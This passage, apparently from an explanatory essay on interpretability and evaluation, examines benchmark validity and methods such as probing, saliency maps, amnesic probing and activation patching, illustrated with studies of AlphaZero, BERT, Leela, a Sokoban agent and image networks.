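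- **Content:** does the test cover the whole construct, or only the part that is easy to measure?
- **Criterion:** do its scores agree with some outside standard?
- **Convergence and discrimination:** do its scores agree with tests of related things, and not with tests of unrelated ones?

Many benchmarks come without such checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine how each of the 445 benchmarks defined and measured its subject. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the definitions the articles gave, 47.8% were contested. When two reviewers assessed the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

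The third check is the most useful for telling a concept from its rivals. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried it out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they claim to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks that had unreliable results or showed too little difference between models. For each remaining pair, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

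Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Benchmarks that share a safety label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. In one analysis, the way benchmarks score answers predicted agreement between them about twice as strongly as what they were meant to measure.

BBQ, a test of social bias, presents a problem much like the rival rules in Hex. It includes items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. A low score is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the model also passes controls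 that require the same reasoning without the stereotype.

These correlations also have limits. Larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so different abilities rise together. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated in the same way, because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height doesn't measure their vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks may also mean that a label like "bias" covers several different things, rather than that the benchmarks are bad.

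A tester could apply the same check to Hex. All seven tests of positive concepts use the same method, in which the opponent is about to win, so an agent that is good at spotting such threats should do well on all seven. The tester could measure each concept by a second method, such as comparing the network's forecasts for boards where the pattern is intact with its forecasts for boards where the pattern is broken. If the tests measure the concepts, results for the bridge under the two methods should agree more closely than results for the bridge and the crescent under the same method.

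The four public agents have a total of 79 saved checkpoints, enough to calculate these correlations. But nearly every score rises during training, so the tester would first have to subtract the score predicted by each checkpoint's overall playing strength. The crescent also contains bridges, so we should expect some agreement between the scores for those two concepts even if both tests are valid. The edge and the bottleneck would make a cleaner comparison.

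## Can looking inside the agent settle what behaviour leaves open?

Two rules can lead to the same move on every test board through different computations inside the network. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what information the network contains, and then do the much harder work of finding out which of it affects the move.

### Information that nothing uses

Suppose one layer of the maze agent's network outputs three numbers. The first is high when something green is on the left, the second when something green is on the right, and the third when the exit is on the left. If the next layer compares the first two numbers and ignores the third, the agent follows green. A probe trained on this layer could still detect with perfect accuracy whether the exit is on the left, because the probe learns its own weights for the three numbers, which can differ from those the next layer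 uses.

Probing studies of game-playing agents are therefore evidence about encoding. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from the evaluation formula of the chess program Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116.

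Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a linear probe for each concept on each of the network's 20 layers, at many points in training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the weights made each probe rely on only some of them. This limited how much the probe could work out for itself. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

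where c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on the raw board and on random target numbers.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the board. The probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. They also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with accuracy that rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. A second training run gave similar results.

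The probes' largest errors show how such a result can mislead. In all 12 of the extreme cases where a probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account. So the probe had found something that usually agrees with Stockfish's evaluation but differs from it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from a confounder that regularly accompanies it, and that their results show correlation, not causation. Probing therefore can't rule out correlated cues, which is the problem behavioural tests were designed to solve.

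### What saliency maps leave out

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this across the screen. Unlike a probe, the map measures an effect on the output. However, it shows only where the important pixels are, not which rule the agent applies to them, because several rules can depend on the same pixels.

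Delfosse and colleagues point out that saliency maps for a trained Pong agent highlight the ball and both paddles. The agent relies on the opponent's paddle, but only changing the game reveals this. Someone looking at the maps would naturally conclude that the agent follows the ball.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers rarely make such checks. They counted 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on reinforcement learning. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

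Atrey and colleagues then tested three of their own explanations by changing the state of the game, which keeps the picture realistic. One concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents are often said to aim for a gap in the wall so that the ball can destroy bricks from behind, and the map did highlight the gap. But when they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on the gap's location, so it didn't simply mark gaps. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims for gaps. The agent might still do so, because an agent that aims for gaps could produce different maps for different locations.

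The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways, for example by resetting it to 0 at irregular intervals or holding it fixed. The agent's reward varied with the change, and it did worse when the score jumped around, but the saliency maps looked nearly the same in every case. Changing the display showed that the agent depended on it, but the maps gave almost no indication of how.

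The third explanation, which had seemed plausible from the saliency maps, was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it. But moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted them. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them.

### Removing information from BERT

A more direct approach is to change the network's activations while leaving the input alone. The researcher proceeds in three steps:

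1. Find the representation of the concept, usually with a probe.
2. Remove or alter it, and let the network continue from there.
3. Check whether behaviour changes as it should if the network uses the concept, and compare the result with a control that alters something else by a similar amount.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. A linear probe effectively finds a direction w in the space of activations along which the concept varies. To remove that direction from an activation vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

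h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w · h = 4 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Now w · h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer extract any information from the vector. But another probe might extract the same information along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe, removed its directions too, and repeated this until the probes were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

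They removed six grammatical properties from BERT's final layer in this way and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict. As a control, they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
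|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The part-of-speech results are good evidence of use, because removing this information damaged word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Probes could read the starts and ends of phrases from BERT's final layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did no harm, so the last step of word prediction apparently didn't need it. Earlier layers may already have used it, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

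Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that a high probe score doesn't imply use.

The answer also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in most of its pre-training, its accuracy was initially about 57%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore play a small part when BERT guesses a word from its context.

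### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network considers future moves when its search is switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning line and that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4, the third move counting both players. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

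The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers can test this with activation patching. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance one with an extra piece. They copied the activations for one square from the altered board's run into the original run and measured the change in the log odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. As with matched test items, this kept most of the simple cues the same.

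In one of the later layers, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. That comparison excludes the altered square and the square of the first move, which should obviously matter.

Jenner and colleagues also found a path that this information takes. The transformer uses attention to pass information between squares, and one link often ran from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting this link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a far larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in the same part of the network together. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

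Together, the three results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But the puzzles were selected to require looking ahead, and most involved a sacrifice that the opponent captures at once. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

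### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

Leela sometimes fails puzzles even though its look-ahead works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer into the part of the network that chooses the move, to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer produced the right solution but the final output was a different move.

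One of the 15 layers could pick the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes could again read the future moves. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's separate forecast of the result also favoured the right move over the one it played.

The right move was usually a check or a capture, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers bias it towards safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they altered the activations to counteract this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A general push towards aggressive moves would also help with puzzles like these, so a full assessment has to count how many other puzzles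 the same change makes the network fail.

As far as anyone has shown, these failures have a different explanation from BERT's failures on HANS or KataGo's on ring-shaped groups. By the definition used here, Leela's network doesn't use the winning combination in a forgotten puzzle, because its move doesn't follow that combination. But a tester who saw only the move might conclude that the network had never found the combination. Training the network further to look ahead on that basis would address the wrong problem.

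### Plans in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from games played with a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban with no built-in search and no model of the game. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent acts as if it plans ahead, and it does better with extra time to compute, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

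To show that the agent plans, Bush and colleagues required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates their consequences, and acts on them. They started with two concepts that could make up a plan. For each square, one is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never".

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 games. The simplest probes used only the activations for the square in question and had 160 parameters, yet they did far better than probes that received the board itself. When the predicted directions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one case, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one.

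The arrows could still be a by-product if the network chose its moves in some other way and merely encoded a forecast of them. Changing the forecast would then not change the moves. But Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan by altering these representations. So the plan helps cause the agent's behaviour, at least in the one agent they studied.

### How an intervention can mislead

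**Removing one concept can damage others.** To remove grammatical relations from BERT, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm. They then gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its last step. This restored word accuracy to at least 92.7% for the other five properties, but to only 73.8% for grammatical relations. The procedure must therefore have removed other useful information too.

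Some concepts can't be separated even in principle. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. If the queen moves out of danger, the king is in check, so any change that makes the queen safe also changes other facts about the position. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for interventions that unintentionally alter more than their target.

**The altered state may be unnatural.** An intervention can produce activations that no real position would produce, and the later layers may respond incoherently. In that case, a change in behaviour would show only that the intervention had disrupted the network. Activation patching reduces this risk because the copied activations come from a real board, but the activations for one square still come from one board and those for the other 63 from another.

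The method used on BERT removes only information that a linear probe can read. If the network also encodes the concept in a more complicated form, or has already used it in an earlier layer, removing the linear version may not change its behaviour. An intervention with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes behaviour in a specific, predicted way.

### Unit tests for concepts

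Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined behavioural tests, probes and interventions into one suite based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for being a concept. According to Fodor, concepts apply to things in the world, different people can share them, they combine to form thoughts and other concepts, and they act as mental causes and effects. He also held that people learn many of their concepts, but Lovering and Pavlick didn't test this because few would dispute that neural networks learn.

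Lovering and Pavlick used artificial images of 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for instance, consists of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean outlines. A "slup" differs from a dax only in layout, and a "blick" differs only in shape. They tested five image networks, three of them pre-trained, using a linear classifier that predicted the class from each network's output.

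| Test | What a system must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Name images correctly when only the relevant features change | Passed, about 98% correct |
| Reuse | Represent "horizontal" so that one probe can detect it in classes the probe hasn't seen | Mostly passed |
| Modularity | Lose the layout without losing the shape or outline | Mostly passed |
| Causal role | Confuse a dax with a slup, but not with a blick, once the layout is removed | All five networks failed |

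The first three results came with conditions. When colour matched the class in 99% of the training images, the pre-trained networks' accuracy on images with unmatched colours fell to about 75%, though chance was only 5.6%. In the reuse test, probes trained on examples of each concept from only one class were right about 75% of the time on new classes, and probes trained on more classes did better.

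The causal test used the same removal method as the BERT study. After Lovering and Pavlick removed layout information from the representation, the probes could no longer detect the layout reliably, but the classifier still distinguished layouts far better than chance. The classifier must have relied on some part of the representation that the probes did not use.

This result has at least two explanations. The networks may represent a dax as a single unit as well as by its parts, with the classifier using only the unit. Or the removal may have been incomplete, since the reported test removed only the most prominent direction for each concept. Removing more directions didn't show which explanation is right, because accuracy then fell for all the concepts, including those that should have stayed intact.

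Lovering and Pavlick also considered whether early layers represent the parts and later layers combine them. In most of the networks, classes became recognisable only in later layers than their parts, and the overall error rates were close to those expected if the networks worked this way. But on individual images, the mistakes about parts and the mistakes about classes mostly didn't match until the final layer. This mismatch is inconclusive, because a probe and a classifier that are both guessing will often disagree. The causal question therefore stayed open, and they suggest that better methods of removal might give a different answer.

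### Joining interventions to behavioural tests

Another way to settle whether a concept has a causal role is to build it into the agent. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with two parts. The first part turns a state into a list of yes-or-no concepts, and the second chooses an action from that list alone. A person can correct a wrong entry and see what the agent does, without searching for the concept among thousands of activations.

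The designer still has to choose the concepts. Raman and colleagues consider a concept relevant to a decision if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions. They measure the worst such confusion by

ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, and the maximum covers all actions and all pairs of states with the same list of concepts. In a simple example, four states form a ring, and the agent earns a point for each step it spends in state 1 or 3. If its only concept is whether the state's number is even, it can earn 9.5 points on average, as much as if it could see the exact state. If its only concept is whether the number is divisible by 3, it earns 9.1, because it can't tell state 1, where it should stay, from state 2, where it should move.

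Raman and colleagues developed an algorithm that selects concepts by this standard. They report that the selected concepts performed as well as or better than concepts chosen by hand, and that correcting the agent's concepts during use then helped more.

Such an agent can still rely on a shortcut. Its action may depend on an entry labelled "exit ahead", but the first part of the agent may fill in that entry whenever it detects something green. Correcting the entry would make the agent behave properly, which shows that the entry affects its action but not that the agent can recognise an exit. The developer would still need a maze with a red exit to test that.

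For an agent that already exists, a tester could carry out an intervention on a diagnostic case. One candidate is the Hex board proposed earlier, where Black's bridge between e5 and f6 is safe and the urgent move is e3. This experiment is also only a proposal:

1. On other boards, train probes to distinguish intact bridges from broken ones, using the same number of pieces in both.
2. Run the network without search on the diagnostic board, and confirm that it prefers e3.
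3. Remove the directions that the probes found, and run it again. If the network uses them to recognise bridges, it should now treat the bridge as an ordinary gap, and some of its preference should shift from e3 to the bridge cells, e6 and f5.
4. Repeat the third step with random directions, and with the directions for another concept, such as the edge. Neither should cause the same shift.
5. Remove the bridge directions on boards without bridges, where the network's moves should stay about the same.

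Each step rules out a different explanation. A network that only blocks the most advanced white chain would fail at the second step. General damage would show up at the fourth or fifth. The search has to stay off throughout, because it could find e3 by trial and error.
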